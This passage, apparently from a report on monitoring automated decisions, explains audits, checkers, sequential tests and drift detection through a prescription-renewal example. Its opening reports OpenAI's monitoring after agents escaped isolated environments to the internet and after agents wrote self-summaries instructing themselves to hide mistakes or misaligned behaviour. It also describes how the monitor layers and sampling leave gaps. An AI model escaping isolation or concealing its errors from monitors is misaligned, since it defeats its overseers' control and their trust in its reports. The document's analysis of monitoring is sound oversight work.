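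The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reported that by late October OpenAI had extended the system to cover all internal Codex traffic and every training run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The system also covered most workloads for other models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described monitoring in most deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

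OpenAI also changed when it runs its checks. Under a limit of 30 minutes after completion, a wrong action in the first minute of a six-hour task could wait six and a half hours for review. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that the model-based reviewer now checks Codex traffic and the most advanced training runs at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checking both at least every 30 minutes.

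The Tribune gives one measured delay, from September, when the monitors took no more than 15 minutes to flag an agent that had reached the internet from an isolated environment. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the July incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. Diario TI points out that nobody outside the company has published a validation of that replay.

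Some discoveries took longer. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri pentru oameni* gives dates for two other cases from 2026, which OpenAI discovered 10 and 22 days after they happened.

### How many flags are right

Even an accurate checker raises mostly mistaken flags when wrong decisions are rare. Leaving aside stray errors for now, the laboratory fault makes 10 of the 2,000 renewals each day wrong. A checker that catches 90% of these flags nine. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 1,990, it adds about 40. The doctors then receive about 49 flags, of which only nine, or 18%, are right.

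Sound decisions far outnumber wrong ones, so a second system that mistakenly flags a small percentage of the sound decisions can raise more false alarms than correct ones, even if it catches nearly all of the wrong decisions. This is called the *base-rate problem*.

| Wrong decisions among 2,000 | Share the checker catches | Sound decisions it wrongly flags | Flags a day | Share of flags that are right |
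|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 2% | 49 | 18% |
| 10 | 50% | 2% | 45 | 11% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.2% | 13 | 69% |
| 1 | 90% | 2% | 41 | 2% |

The doctors' workload depends far more on the number of mistaken flags than on how many wrong decisions the checker catches. Cutting mistaken flags from 2% to 0.2% removes about three-quarters of the work, while a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 50% removes only four flags a day. A team that judges its checker by the length of the queue could therefore overlook a serious drop in the catch rate. In the last row, where the service is working well, the doctors see about one correct flag a day among 40 mistaken ones, so they may start closing flags without reading them properly.

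An 18% success rate is still much better than random selection. Doctors would have to read 200 randomly chosen renewals to find one that the fault had made wrong, but only five or six flagged ones.

The checker would also catch 18 of the service's 20 stray errors a day, bringing the total to about 66 flags, of which 27 are right. This raises the share of correct flags, but only nine of them come from the fault, and the total doesn't distinguish those from the stray errors.

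### Repeated flags of one kind

When the laboratory changes its unit, flags rise from about 58 a day to 66. Chance alone moves the daily total by seven or eight either way, so the rise would not look unusual.

Grouping the flags by laboratory makes the fault obvious. Suppose 20 laboratories each supply the results for 100 renewals a day. On a normal day, each laboratory's renewals receive about three flags. After the change, the affected laboratory's renewals receive about 12. Across all 20 laboratories, a daily count of 12 or more at any one of them would happen by chance only about once in three years. The service can therefore recognise this fault on its first day, even though most of that day's flags are wrong.

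Someone has to group the flags by the right feature without knowing in advance which one it will be. If the log records the laboratory, clinic, medicine and rule version, the service can try each in turn, although trying more groupings also produces more clusters by chance. The service can also group flags by the checker's written reasons. As with a random audit, two flags that both mention an impossible fall in creatinine may be enough for an attentive doctor to suspect a fault.

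OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes tracking flags over time to spot new behaviours and old ones that return. For example, Mediafax reports that OpenAI monitored the summaries that agents write for their own later use and found some that contained instructions to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour. Such summaries made up 2.15% of those monitored in the training of GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% in that of GPT-6 Astra.

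Some of those flags were probably mistaken. An eightfold difference would still mean the models behaved differently if the same checker read both sets and made mistakes at a similar rate. But if OpenAI changed the checker in between, that could explain part of the difference.

### Setting a limit on mistaken flags

Since mistaken flags determine the workload, an organisation would like to set their rate in advance. This is hard when a decision takes many steps. A coding agent may read files, edit them and run tests, and a checker can score its work after every step. If each check wrongly flagged 2% of sound runs, and the checks were independent, the checker would flag about 18% of sound runs over ten steps.

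Even when the checker's scores are accurate probabilities, a user can reject far more successful runs than intended. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) show this in *E-valuator* with a small example, restated here as 100,000 runs at very hard tasks. The checker gives 99,000 runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1,000 a 50% chance. Both probabilities are correct, so 495 runs in the first group succeed and 500 in the second. A user who rejects every run with a chance below 1%, hoping to lose only 1% of the successes, rejects the whole first group and loses 495 of the 995 successes, or about half.

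E-valuator takes the scores of any checker and limits the share of successful runs that it ever flags. Sadhuka and colleagues call this share the false alarm rate. After each step, the method compares two explanations of the scores so far:

M = (probability of these scores in a run that fails) / (probability of these scores in a run that succeeds)

M starts at 1. If the first score is three times as common in failing runs as in successful ones, M rises to 3. If the second score, given the first, is twice as common in failing runs, M rises to 6. When both probabilities are exact, Ville's inequality guarantees that M reaches 1/α in at most a fraction α of successful runs, however long they last. An alarm at M = 50 would therefore go off in at most 2% of successful runs.

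Nobody knows the exact probabilities, so E-valuator estimates M from past runs with known results. Part of this *calibration set* trains a simple statistical model for each step. From the rest, the method takes the successful runs, notes the highest M that each one reached and sets the alarm level near the top of that list. With probability at least 1 − δ, the alarm will then flag no more than a share α of future successful runs. The calibration set must contain at least

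n = log δ / log(1 − α)

successful runs in this second part. Sadhuka and colleagues divide the total allowance so that α takes 90% of it and δ takes 10%. For a 2% limit, this requires 343 successful runs. With fewer, the method sets the alarm level at infinity and never flags anything.

Sadhuka and colleagues tried the method on six sets of mathematics and general questions, using two agents that call tools and one model that reasons step by step. They used 20% of each set for calibration in the main experiments and repeated the split 50 times. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they compared the methods with the limit at 40%:

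| Method | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw checker scores | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated M with a variant of Ville's limit | 84% | 41% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Raw scores with a calibrated alarm level | 36% | 12% |

E-valuator flagged the most failures of any method that stayed within the limit, and this held on the other sets too, apart from some ties. It was also often faster. On MATH, a set of competition problems, with the limit at 30%, it ended failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the others. Stopping runs early also saved computing. On MATH, E-valuator kept 86% of the model's original accuracy with 84% of the text the model would otherwise have generated, whereas three of the other methods needed more than 98% of that text for a comparable result.

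A guaranteed limit on mistaken flags may still be too high to be useful. If the renewal service flagged 31% of its sound decisions, the doctors would get more than 600 mistaken flags a day. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration set. If the service took on a clinic with much older patients, sound renewals there might look unusual and be flagged more often than the limit allows. Each renewal has only one score, so the method's main advantage applies to longer work, such as code changes.

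Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a user can reverse the test to limit missed failures instead. The calibration set then has to include examples of failure, and none exist for a fault that has never happened.

### Looking at what the checker passed

Critics of full checking object that flagged cases can never show what the checker misses. A 90% catch rate is an average over known errors, so the same checker might catch every dangerous combination of medicines and none of the renewals with a misread kidney result. The laboratory fault would then add 10 wrong renewals a day but almost no flags, so the doctors' queue would look normal.

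Supporters can answer this by auditing a random sample of the unflagged cases. If doctors read 50 of the roughly 1,940 unflagged renewals each day, they will find the first error from the laboratory after almost four days on average. That is slower than the 100-case audit, which takes two days, but it doesn't depend on the checker.

Such an audit also measures how many wrong renewals the checker misses. If the checker misses three a day, 3,000 audits of unflagged cases will turn up four or five wrong renewals. If the doctors find none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged renewals are wrong, or about two a day. With 27 correct flags a day, the checker would then be catching at least 93% of wrong renewals.

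A clean audit is weaker evidence when the events are much rarer. If OpenAI audited 3,000 unflagged trajectories out of 10 million and found nothing, up to 10,000 missed cases could remain.

NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends the model-based reviewer a random 5% of the activity that its probes don't flag. According to Diario TI, the company does this because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment. If the probes can't detect some behaviour, the first case to reach the reviewer will be the 20th on average, as in a 5% audit by people. If the reviewer can't recognise the behaviour either, the sample won't help. Codex traffic and the most advanced training runs skip the probes, so the reviewer reads all of that activity. OpenAI's page also lists audits of current internal traffic, replays of recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming as ways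 of evaluating the system.

### The cost of reading everything

At the earlier price of $10 per review, 100 random audits cost the renewal service $1,000 a day. If a machine check costs 5 cents, checking all 2,000 renewals costs $100, and having doctors review the 66 flagged renewals costs another $660.

In the table, a fault counts as recognised once a doctor has seen two of its cases, assuming that doctors read every case on the day it comes in. A fault is "visible" if the checker catches 90% of its errors and "invisible" if the checker catches none.

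| Arrangement | Cost a day | Wrong renewals before recognition, visible fault | Wrong renewals before recognition, invisible fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random audits | $1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Checker alone | $760 | Up to about 10 | No limit |
| Checker and 50 audits of unflagged cases | $1,260 | Up to about 10 | About 80 |

The checker alone costs less than random audits and lets the service recognise visible faults sooner, but an invisible fault can continue until a patient or pharmacist notices it. The checker and the audit together cost more than random audits alone and still take longer to detect invisible faults. Whether the combination is worth the money depends on what share of faults the checker can detect, which the service will learn only from the audit.

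Doctors account for most of the cost, and their share grows with the service. At 10,000 renewals a day, the same checker would raise about 330 flags, which doctors would need nearly 28 hours to read. A random sample could stay at 100 cases and still measure the error rate as precisely. A growing service therefore has to reduce its mistaken flags or have a second machine sort them, as OpenAI does.

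Layering also cuts the cost of machine checking. If a cheap probe flags 10% of cases and the service adds a random 5% of the rest, the expensive checker reads 14.5% of all cases. For the renewal service, this would save about $85 a day before the cost of the probe, which is hardly worth the added risk of a miss. For 10 million coding sessions at the same 5 cents each, the checker's bill would fall from $500,000 to $72,500.

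## The case for watching outcomes and statistical signals

Random audits and checkers judge decisions one at a time. Supporters of statistical monitoring prefer to use figures the service already collects, such as incoming kidney results, the share of requests that go to a doctor and the number of complaints. A program compares these figures with their normal levels, and staff investigate when a difference is too large to be chance.

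Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for this approach in medicine. They cite a review that found that only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for monitoring after release. Clinicians often check performance by hand and at irregular intervals, so a decline may harm patients before anyone notices it. Dolin and colleagues instead want statistical tests with stated probabilities of raising a false alarm and of missing a decline of a given size. The FDA has its own research project on monitoring data drift and the performance of AI models.

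In their scheme, the service first tests whether its data have changed. They distinguish three kinds of change:

- In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right decision for any given patient stays the same, as when the service takes on a clinic with older patients.
- In a *label shift*, an outcome becomes more or less common, as flu does in winter.
- In *concept drift*, the right decision changes for the same inputs, for example because of a new medical guideline.

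If the data have changed, the service tests whether its decisions have worsened by more than an agreed margin and looks for the patients affected. The scheme covers models that predict something, such as a diagnosis or a risk, but not language models.

### The order in which signals appear

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, sorts the available signals into seven categories and estimates how late each one appears. Changes in a system's inputs show within minutes or hours, while overrides and complaints take days to weeks. For most decision classes the order is roughly this:

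| Signal | Usual time to appear | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or shifted inputs | Minutes to hours | A changed unit, a broken data feed, a new kind of patient | A changed law or guideline |
| Approval and refusal rates | Hours to days | A fault that pushes many decisions the same way | Wrong approvals and wrong refusals that cancel out |
| Overrides by staff | Days to weeks | Errors that staff come across | Decisions that nobody looks at |
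| Complaints and calls | Days to weeks | Errors that upset the person affected | Errors that the person does not notice or benefits from |
| Successful appeals | Weeks to months | Wrong refusals that a second decision-maker has confirmed | Wrong approvals, and people who never appeal |
| Final outcomes | Months to years | Actual harm, fraud or unpaid debts | What would have happened under the opposite decision |

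The laboratory fault is easy to detect with the first signal. Creatinine results that used to be around 90 are suddenly around 1. A routine comparison of each laboratory's results with those of the previous month would show this on the first morning, even if nobody had foreseen a change of unit.

The comparison has to be made separately for each laboratory, though. A common measure is the *population stability index* (PSI). The service sorts its old results into ten bands that each hold 10% of them, and then works out for each band

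(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The index is the sum of the ten figures. Solozobov notes that financial firms typically treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift. The affected laboratory supplies 5% of the service's results. When all of these fall into the lowest band, that band's share rises from 10% to only 14.5%, and the index for the whole service is about 0.02. For the laboratory alone, the index would be far above 0.2.

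Referral rates would also show this fault if they were tracked separately for each laboratory. Suppose the software handles 100 requests a day from each laboratory and normally sends 15 to a doctor. After the unit changes at one laboratory, the software renews 10 of those 15 without review, so that laboratory's referrals fall from 15 a day to 5. Across all 20 laboratories, referrals fall only from 300 to 290, a drop small enough to look like chance.

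The later signals depend on people. Staff can override only the decisions they see, and after handover they see few. Complaints can also rise for reasons unrelated to the software, such as a policy change or too few staff answering the phones. A successful appeal is better evidence than a complaint because somebody has reviewed the case, but a patient who was given unsafe tablets has no refusal to appeal.

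### Evidence that arrives late or never

Final outcomes are the most direct evidence but usually the slowest to arrive. Solozobov gives a label delay of 30 to 180 days for payment fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where a lender may have to wait until the loan is due. The label delay is added to the time a test needs to collect enough cases. With the 90-day delay for kidney damage and a test that needs 30 days' worth of outcomes, the service detects the fault after 120 days and 1,200 wrong renewals.

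An organisation can shorten the wait with a *surrogate*, an earlier result that usually goes with the outcome it cares about. Dolin and colleagues give the example of replacing a 90-day outcome with readmission to hospital within 30 days. The renewal service could ask patients for another blood test after two weeks. But the link between a surrogate and the real outcome can weaken over time, so somebody has to keep checking it. Organisations can also combine many AI verdicts with a few human ones, if the human ones are reliable.

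Another way is to estimate the final total from the cases that resolve early. If customers normally report 20% of frauds within a week, a bank can multiply the first week's reports by five. This fails when the timing of reports changes. If a new app led customers to report 30% of frauds in the first week, the same calculation would show a 50% rise in fraud even though the true amount had not changed.

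Some decisions never receive a label showing whether they were right. A lender learns whether the people it accepted repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*. Suppose a lender refuses 200 of its 1,000 applicants a day, and a fault makes it refuse another 50 who would have repaid. The repayment record of the remaining 750 stays as good as before, so a lender that watches only repayments would not notice the fault.

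The lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, and see how many repay. If it approved 2% of its 250 daily refusals, it would lend to five extra people a day, one of whom, on average, the fault would have excluded. Some of the others would default, so the lender would lose money to get this information. A medical service could not reasonably hand out tablets it believes are dangerous, so doctors would have to review a sample of its refusals instead.

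### A running total of errors

Once the service has labels from outcomes or doctors' audits, it needs a way to tell a real rise in errors from a run of bad luck. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, for this purpose in 1954. The chart is a running total that goes up after each wrong decision and down after each right one.

To set it up, the service chooses its baseline error rate, p₀, and the raised rate that it wants to detect, p₁. With p₀ at 1% and p₁ at 1.5%, the steps are:

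1. Start the total at zero.
2. For each wrong decision, add ln(p₁/p₀), which is 0.405.
3. For each right decision, subtract ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)), which is 0.005.
4. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level.

The size of each step reflects how strongly the decision points to a fault. A wrong decision is 1.5 times as likely at the raised rate as at baseline, so its step is 0.405, the natural logarithm of 1.5. A right decision is almost equally likely at both rates, so it barely changes the total.

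One wrong decision raises the total by as much as 80 right decisions lower it. At baseline, about one decision in 100 is wrong, so the total keeps returning to zero. With the laboratory fault, about one in 67 is wrong, and the total climbs. In a day of 100 audits, one error lowers the total by about 0.10 and two raise it by 0.31. Neither result would worry anyone by itself, but the total rises by an average of 0.11 a day while the fault lasts.

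Without the reset to zero, a year of sound decisions before the fault would push the total far below zero, and the fault would have to run for a long time just to bring it back up to zero.

The same chart works for any event that either happens or does not, such as a referral, an override or a complaint.

### The price of fewer false alarms

A low alarm level catches faults early but produces more false alarms. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, worked out how the two are related. Let γ be the average number of cases between false alarms. When false alarms are rare, the shortest average delay that any method can guarantee, measured in cases, is about

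ln γ / D

where D is the average amount of evidence for the fault that each case supplies once the fault has begun. For right and wrong decisions,

D = p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a paper on detecting when a language model starts to make things up, explains the formula as a budget of evidence. To keep false alarms to one in γ cases, a detector has to collect ln γ units of evidence before it raises an alarm, and it collects D units per case. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of this field, Lorden showed that Page's chart reaches the resulting minimum delay as γ becomes large, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that no other method does better at any γ under Lorden's measure of delay.

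Suppose doctors audit 100 renewals a day and the service accepts one false alarm per 100,000 audited cases, or one in about 2.7 years. Then ln γ is 11.5. If the error rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, D is only 0.0011, so detection takes about 10,500 cases, or 105 days, and the fault causes 1,050 wrong renewals in that time. If the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, D is 0.041 and detection takes about 280 cases, or three days. The larger fault causes 80 extra wrong renewals a day instead of 10, but fewer in total, about 220, because each audited case provides 38 times as much evidence.

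105 days is too pessimistic a forecast for the renewal service. An alarm level of 11.5 guarantees at least 100,000 cases between false alarms, but for the smaller fault the real gap is over 100 million cases, by a standard approximation. The service can therefore lower the alarm level to about 4.5 and still have only one false alarm per 100,000 cases. At that level, the chart takes about 33 days to detect the fault.

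| Average time between false alarms | Rise to 1.5%, by the formula | Rise to 1.5%, tuned chart | Rise to 5%, by the formula | Rise to 5%, tuned chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 84 days | 15 days | 2.2 days | 1.1 days |
| 1,000 days | 105 days | 33 days | 2.8 days | 1.7 days |
| 10,000 days | 126 days | 54 days | 3.3 days | 2.2 days |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection of the small fault by about three weeks, but delays detection of the large one by only about half a day. These figures assume that the total is zero when the fault begins. In practice, one or two recent stray errors will often have raised it already, shortening the time to detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls Lorden's measure pessimistic for a similar reason, since it assumes the least helpful run of cases before the change.

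No chart detects a fault fastest for every possible starting date, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, points out. Lorden therefore compared methods by their worst case.

Even 33 days is slow, since a doctor who asks why each renewal was wrong would see two cases from the same laboratory in four days. A chart detects a fault much faster when the signal is stronger. If the laboratory's referrals fall from 15% to 5% of requests, D is 0.051, and by the formula the chart needs about 230 requests, or just over two days. By then the fault has caused about 23 wrong renewals, and the chart has detected it without any audits by doctors.

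More charts produce more false alarms. If each of 20 laboratories has its own referral chart with one false alarm per 1,000 days, staff will face a false alarm every 50 days on average. With six signals for each laboratory, there would be 120 charts and a false alarm about every eight days. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control the share of alarms that are false across all monitors. These methods require stronger evidence from each chart, so faults take longer to detect.

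### Looking at the results every day

The conventional test in the argument for random audits needed about 2,800 cases and had a 5% chance of a false alarm. The 5% figure holds only if the service waits for all 2,800 cases and checks the result once. A manager with a dashboard will probably check every morning, which raises the chance of a false alarm.

Each look at the figures is another chance for a false alarm. If the service ran a separate 5% test on each day's figures, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days would be 79%. The risk rises more slowly if the service repeatedly tests the accumulated figures, because each result resembles the last, but ten evenly spaced looks still raise the chance from 5% to about 19%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that somebody who keeps looking is certain to get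 a false alarm eventually.

*Anytime-valid* tests avoid this problem. They work like a bet against a claim, such as that the error rate is no higher than 1%. Staff start with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiply it by 1.5 after each wrong decision and by about 0.995 after each right one. If the claim is true, the stake does not grow on average and, like M in the E-valuator method, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Staff can therefore check the stake after every case and stop whenever they like. Mathematicians call such a stake an *e-process*.

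If the true error rate is 1.5%, the stake reaches 20 after about 2,700 cases on average. That is about as many as the conventional test needs, and nobody has to wait for a fixed end date.

The simple version works badly for faults that begin late, because the stake shrinks while the service is sound. After a year of 100 audits a day, almost nothing is left of it. If a fault began then, the stake would take about another 347 days to reach 20.

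Zhou and colleagues divide the stake among many possible starting dates, a remedy from the 1960s. If the service puts a thousandth of its stake on each of the next 1,000 days, the bet placed on the right day has to grow 20,000-fold, which takes about 90 days. Page's chart takes only 33 days but gives a weaker guarantee. It will raise a false alarm about once every 1,000 days, whereas the divided bet has at most a 5% chance of ever raising one. An organisation that can easily investigate an occasional false alarm will usually prefer the chart, while a regulator that would withdraw a product after an alarm has more reason to want the divided bet.

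### Detecting faults without labels

Input and refusal signals need no labels, which makes them attractive when outcomes take months. Solozobov tested how well such signals work on 590,540 online purchases from a public fraud data set that covers 182 days. He trained a deliberately simple fraud model on the first 30 days, then tracked the inputs, the model's scores and its uncertainty through five further 30-day windows.

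Since the data had little drift of their own, Solozobov added some in three versions. In the first, random noise distorted three of the inputs. The second had both noise and a growing share of wrong labels. In the third, Solozobov left the inputs alone and relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate purchases. The combined signal differed clearly from the undisturbed data in all five windows of each of the first two versions, but in none of the windows of the third.

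In the third version, the signals could not change, however wrong the decisions became, because they are calculated from the inputs alone and the inputs stayed the same. In the last window, a quality score that used the true labels had fallen to 0.008, while the score estimated without them was 0.294, the same as in the undisturbed data.

In the Australian benefit cancellations, for example, the law changed but the inputs and the software did not, so a monitor that watched only inputs and cancellation rates would have missed the error. Appeals, complaints or an auditor who knew the new law might have revealed it.

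The experiment has other limits. It used artificial drift and counted a detection whenever the disturbed data differed from the undisturbed data, a comparison no real service can make. It also covered only three of Solozobov's seven categories. One it left out, disagreement between two models that learned in different ways, might reveal some changes that input monitoring misses. But if both models learned the old law, they would still agree after it changed.

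### Alarms about harmless change

Critics of drift detection say most of its alarms are for harmless changes. Real data are always changing, and with enough cases a test will detect differences too small to matter. Solozobov cites research on supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, who found that every test for drift was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

In a second experiment, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) followed 1.37 million loans from the Lending Club, an American online lender, between 2008 and 2018. A model trained only on the 2008 loans scored all the later ones, and four monitors compared each year with 2008. Without any added drift, two monitors raised an alarm in 2009. The overall rating reached "critical" in 2011, and from 2012 all four monitors raised alarms every year.

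Some of this drift may well have mattered, since the share of loans in default rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017. But a monitor that is always in alarm can't warn staff of a new fault. When Solozobov distorted the inputs on top of the natural drift, the overall rating score changed in only one of the ten years. The underlying index figures still rose, by up to 1.8, so staff who followed those instead of the rating might have noticed the distortion. A lender that regularly retrained its model and updated its comparison year would have fewer such alarms, but it would risk accepting a slow decline as normal.

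The data set contains only accepted loans, so it cannot show whether the model would have treated refused applicants correctly.

Dolin and colleagues' second stage is one answer to this objection, since a change in the data leads to action only if performance has fallen by more than the agreed margin. This requires labels. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, propose a different test for long-lasting plans, such as the division of a city into police zones. Their method, RADAR, asks whether a clearly better plan now exists:

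1. It works out from the original plan how the planners must have weighed their goals, for example short response times against an even workload.
2. It uses half of the recent data to find the best plan under those priorities.
3. It compares the old plan with the new one on the other half, and raises an alarm if the old one is worse by more than an agreed tolerance.

Zheng and colleagues tried this on a made-up problem in which a shop divides its space among clothing, footwear and accessories, with pictures of the products as data. In the harmless version, customers wanted different kinds of clothing but the same amount of it. In the harmful version, the amounts changed in a way that called for a different division of space while hardly affecting the shop's current costs. Each test had a target of 5% false alarms, and these are the results for the largest shift they report in detail, over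 50 repetitions:

| Test | Alarms after a harmless shift | Alarms after a harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 6% | 68% |
| Any change in the data | 100% | 66% |
| Change in the average of the data | 100% | 14% |
| Change in the cost of the current plan | 6% | 4% |

RADAR avoided nearly all alarms for harmless shifts, but it missed the largest harmful shift about a third of the time. For smaller harmful shifts, it raised an alarm in only 14% or 38% of repetitions.

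Zheng and colleagues also applied RADAR to Atlanta's police zones, which stayed the same from December 2011 until March 2019. A conventional test for change raised an alarm at every check. RADAR first raised one in June 2016, almost three years before the police department replaced the zones. The new zones reduced the imbalance in workload by 43%, so a better plan existed by 2019. There is no independent evidence of when the old zones became inadequate, so RADAR's alarm may have come too early or too late.

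The method needs a formula for what the organisation is trying to achieve. The renewal service could use the method to check whether a different limit for kidney results would now serve patients better, but it would first have to decide how many unnecessary doctor's appointments it would accept to prevent one case of kidney damage.

### Rules that were wrong from the first day

Drift detection compares the present with the past, so it can't reveal a fault that has been part of the baseline since handover.

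Dolin and colleagues address this with *specification threshold testing*, which compares current performance with a fixed requirement. If the service has committed to an error rate of at most 1%, it can test its audit results against that figure from the first day. The anytime-valid test above does this, and would take about 27 days to reject the claim of at most 1% if the true rate were 1.5%.

A pilot can supply the fixed figure, as HMRC's Child Benefit pilot could have done. Investigators confirmed 54% of the matches they investigated in the pilot and 38% in the rollout. At those rates, a running test would have needed about 60 completed investigations on average to show that the rollout was doing worse. This assumes that the pilot's cases were comparable and that the first investigations to finish were typical. Cases in which the claimant answers quickly may well be atypical.

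The requirement determines which faults the test can detect. If the service had promised only to keep its error rate below 2%, the test would never detect a fault that raised the rate to 1.5%. The average error rate can also meet the requirement while one group of patients fares much worse.

Zhou and colleagues designed their method to find such groups with few cases. The auditor chooses each case based on earlier results and bets that the system falls short of the requirement for some group that makes up at least 5% of all cases. Because the test is anytime-valid, the auditor may follow up suspicions and stop at any point. A second bet, which can start only after an agreed number of cases, tests whether the search has failed to find a weak group. If the second bet succeeds, the system has passed this audit, but the pass is worth little if the auditor searched badly.

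They tried it on a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human readers had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The model's output matched their labels 88% of the time overall, so it would have met the required 83% on average, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The automated auditor was not given the categories, but it learned to pick most of its cases from the ones with low agreement.

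An auditor who already suspected the worst category, and guessed its accuracy correctly, would need about 17 cases to show that its accuracy fell short. Similarly, in a separate simulation, Zhou and colleagues found that an auditor who knew the weak group needed 15 to 25 cases. Because the auditor chooses difficult cases, this kind of audit can't provide an overall error rate, and the renewal service would still need its random sample for that.

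## The case for human review before a decision takes effect

Audits, checkers and statistical charts all find a fault after some wrong decisions have taken effect. Doctors doing a careful 5% random audit catch the first unsafe renewal when about 20 have reached patients. Supporters of prior review argue that if the harm is immediate or permanent, no detection window is short enough, so a person should approve the decision first. The Utah Medical Licensing Board, for example, has objected to automated prescription renewals.

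The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls the time before a decision takes effect the critical window, because a person can still prevent the harm. Sampling audits come too late to do this, and people whose cases fall outside the sample have no immediate route to a remedy.

EDPS also warns that errors outside the sample may stay hidden. An audit can estimate the error rate accurately and still leave a patient with a wrong renewal if it is among the 1,900 that nobody read.

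### What a reviewer needs

EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues (2024):

- The reviewer has a way to intervene, such as a button that holds a renewal.
- The reviewer has the information needed to judge the decision. For the laboratory fault, this includes the patient's earlier kidney results and their units.
- The reviewer has the authority to overrule the software and can use it without fear of punishment.
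- The reviewer has "fitting intentions", which means trying to reduce risk and not, for example, just to clear the queue.

Organisations often fail to meet the conditions for effective human review. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally overrule it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to find overpayments, staff were responsible for reviewing the debt notices. Managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed notices without reviewing them properly.

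For the condition on authority, EDPS cites Ben Green (2022), who criticised policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Under such policies, the presence of a reviewer can make a defective system look acceptable. EDPS therefore wants institutions to evaluate and approve systems publicly before using them, and to prohibit unlawful ones outright.

### Every case, adverse cases or a chance to object

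The strictest design has a person approve every decision. For the renewal service, this would take about 21 doctors and would undo the handover. The service could instead require approval only for the 20 daily renewals for patients who take lithium, which would take one doctor 100 minutes a day.

Reviewers have less work if only adverse decisions, such as refusing a treatment or stopping a benefit, need approval and favourable ones take effect at once. This design works if the serious harm comes from refusals, but in the renewal service it comes from approvals. A doctor who saw only refusals would never see the renewals that the laboratory fault makes unsafe. An organisation therefore has to work out which mistakes are dangerous before it decides which decisions need approval.

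Under the third design, the organisation announces a decision and gives the person affected time to object before it takes effect. HMRC later introduced such a notice period in its Child Benefit checks. Suppose a benefits office decides to stop 200 payments a day, and a fault makes 10 of those decisions wrong. Each family has 30 days to object. If the first objections lead the office to recognise the fault on day 12, it has sent 120 wrong letters, but no family has lost a payment because of the fault. With only seven days' notice, 50 families would already have lost payments.

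A notice period that is longer than the detection delay can protect even families who never open the letter, because the office can withdraw all the wrong letters once it recognises the fault. This works only if someone compares the objections with one another. If staff only correct each case as a complaint arrives, families who don't complain lose their payments on day 30.

A notice period also delays the office's 190 correct decisions a day. If each payment is worth $5 a day, a month's notice costs $28,500 for each day's decisions, although the office may recover some of that money. Notice also works only if people recognise the mistake. The EDPS wants organisations to explain decisions clearly enough for people to challenge them, but a patient can't object to an unsafe renewal that looks exactly like the previous ones.

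### How Medicare reviews refusals

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, is testing approval of adverse decisions on a large scale. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, announced its six-year trial, WISeR, in *Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). The trial began in January 2026. In each of six states, a private company uses AI and other software to review requests for procedures that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, the trial excludes emergency services and treatments where a delay could put the patient at substantial risk.

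CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to review a request and confirm that it fails Medicare's coverage criteria before a participating company refuses it. The guide does not require the same review for approvals. The company should normally decide within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient. After a refusal, the provider can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise.

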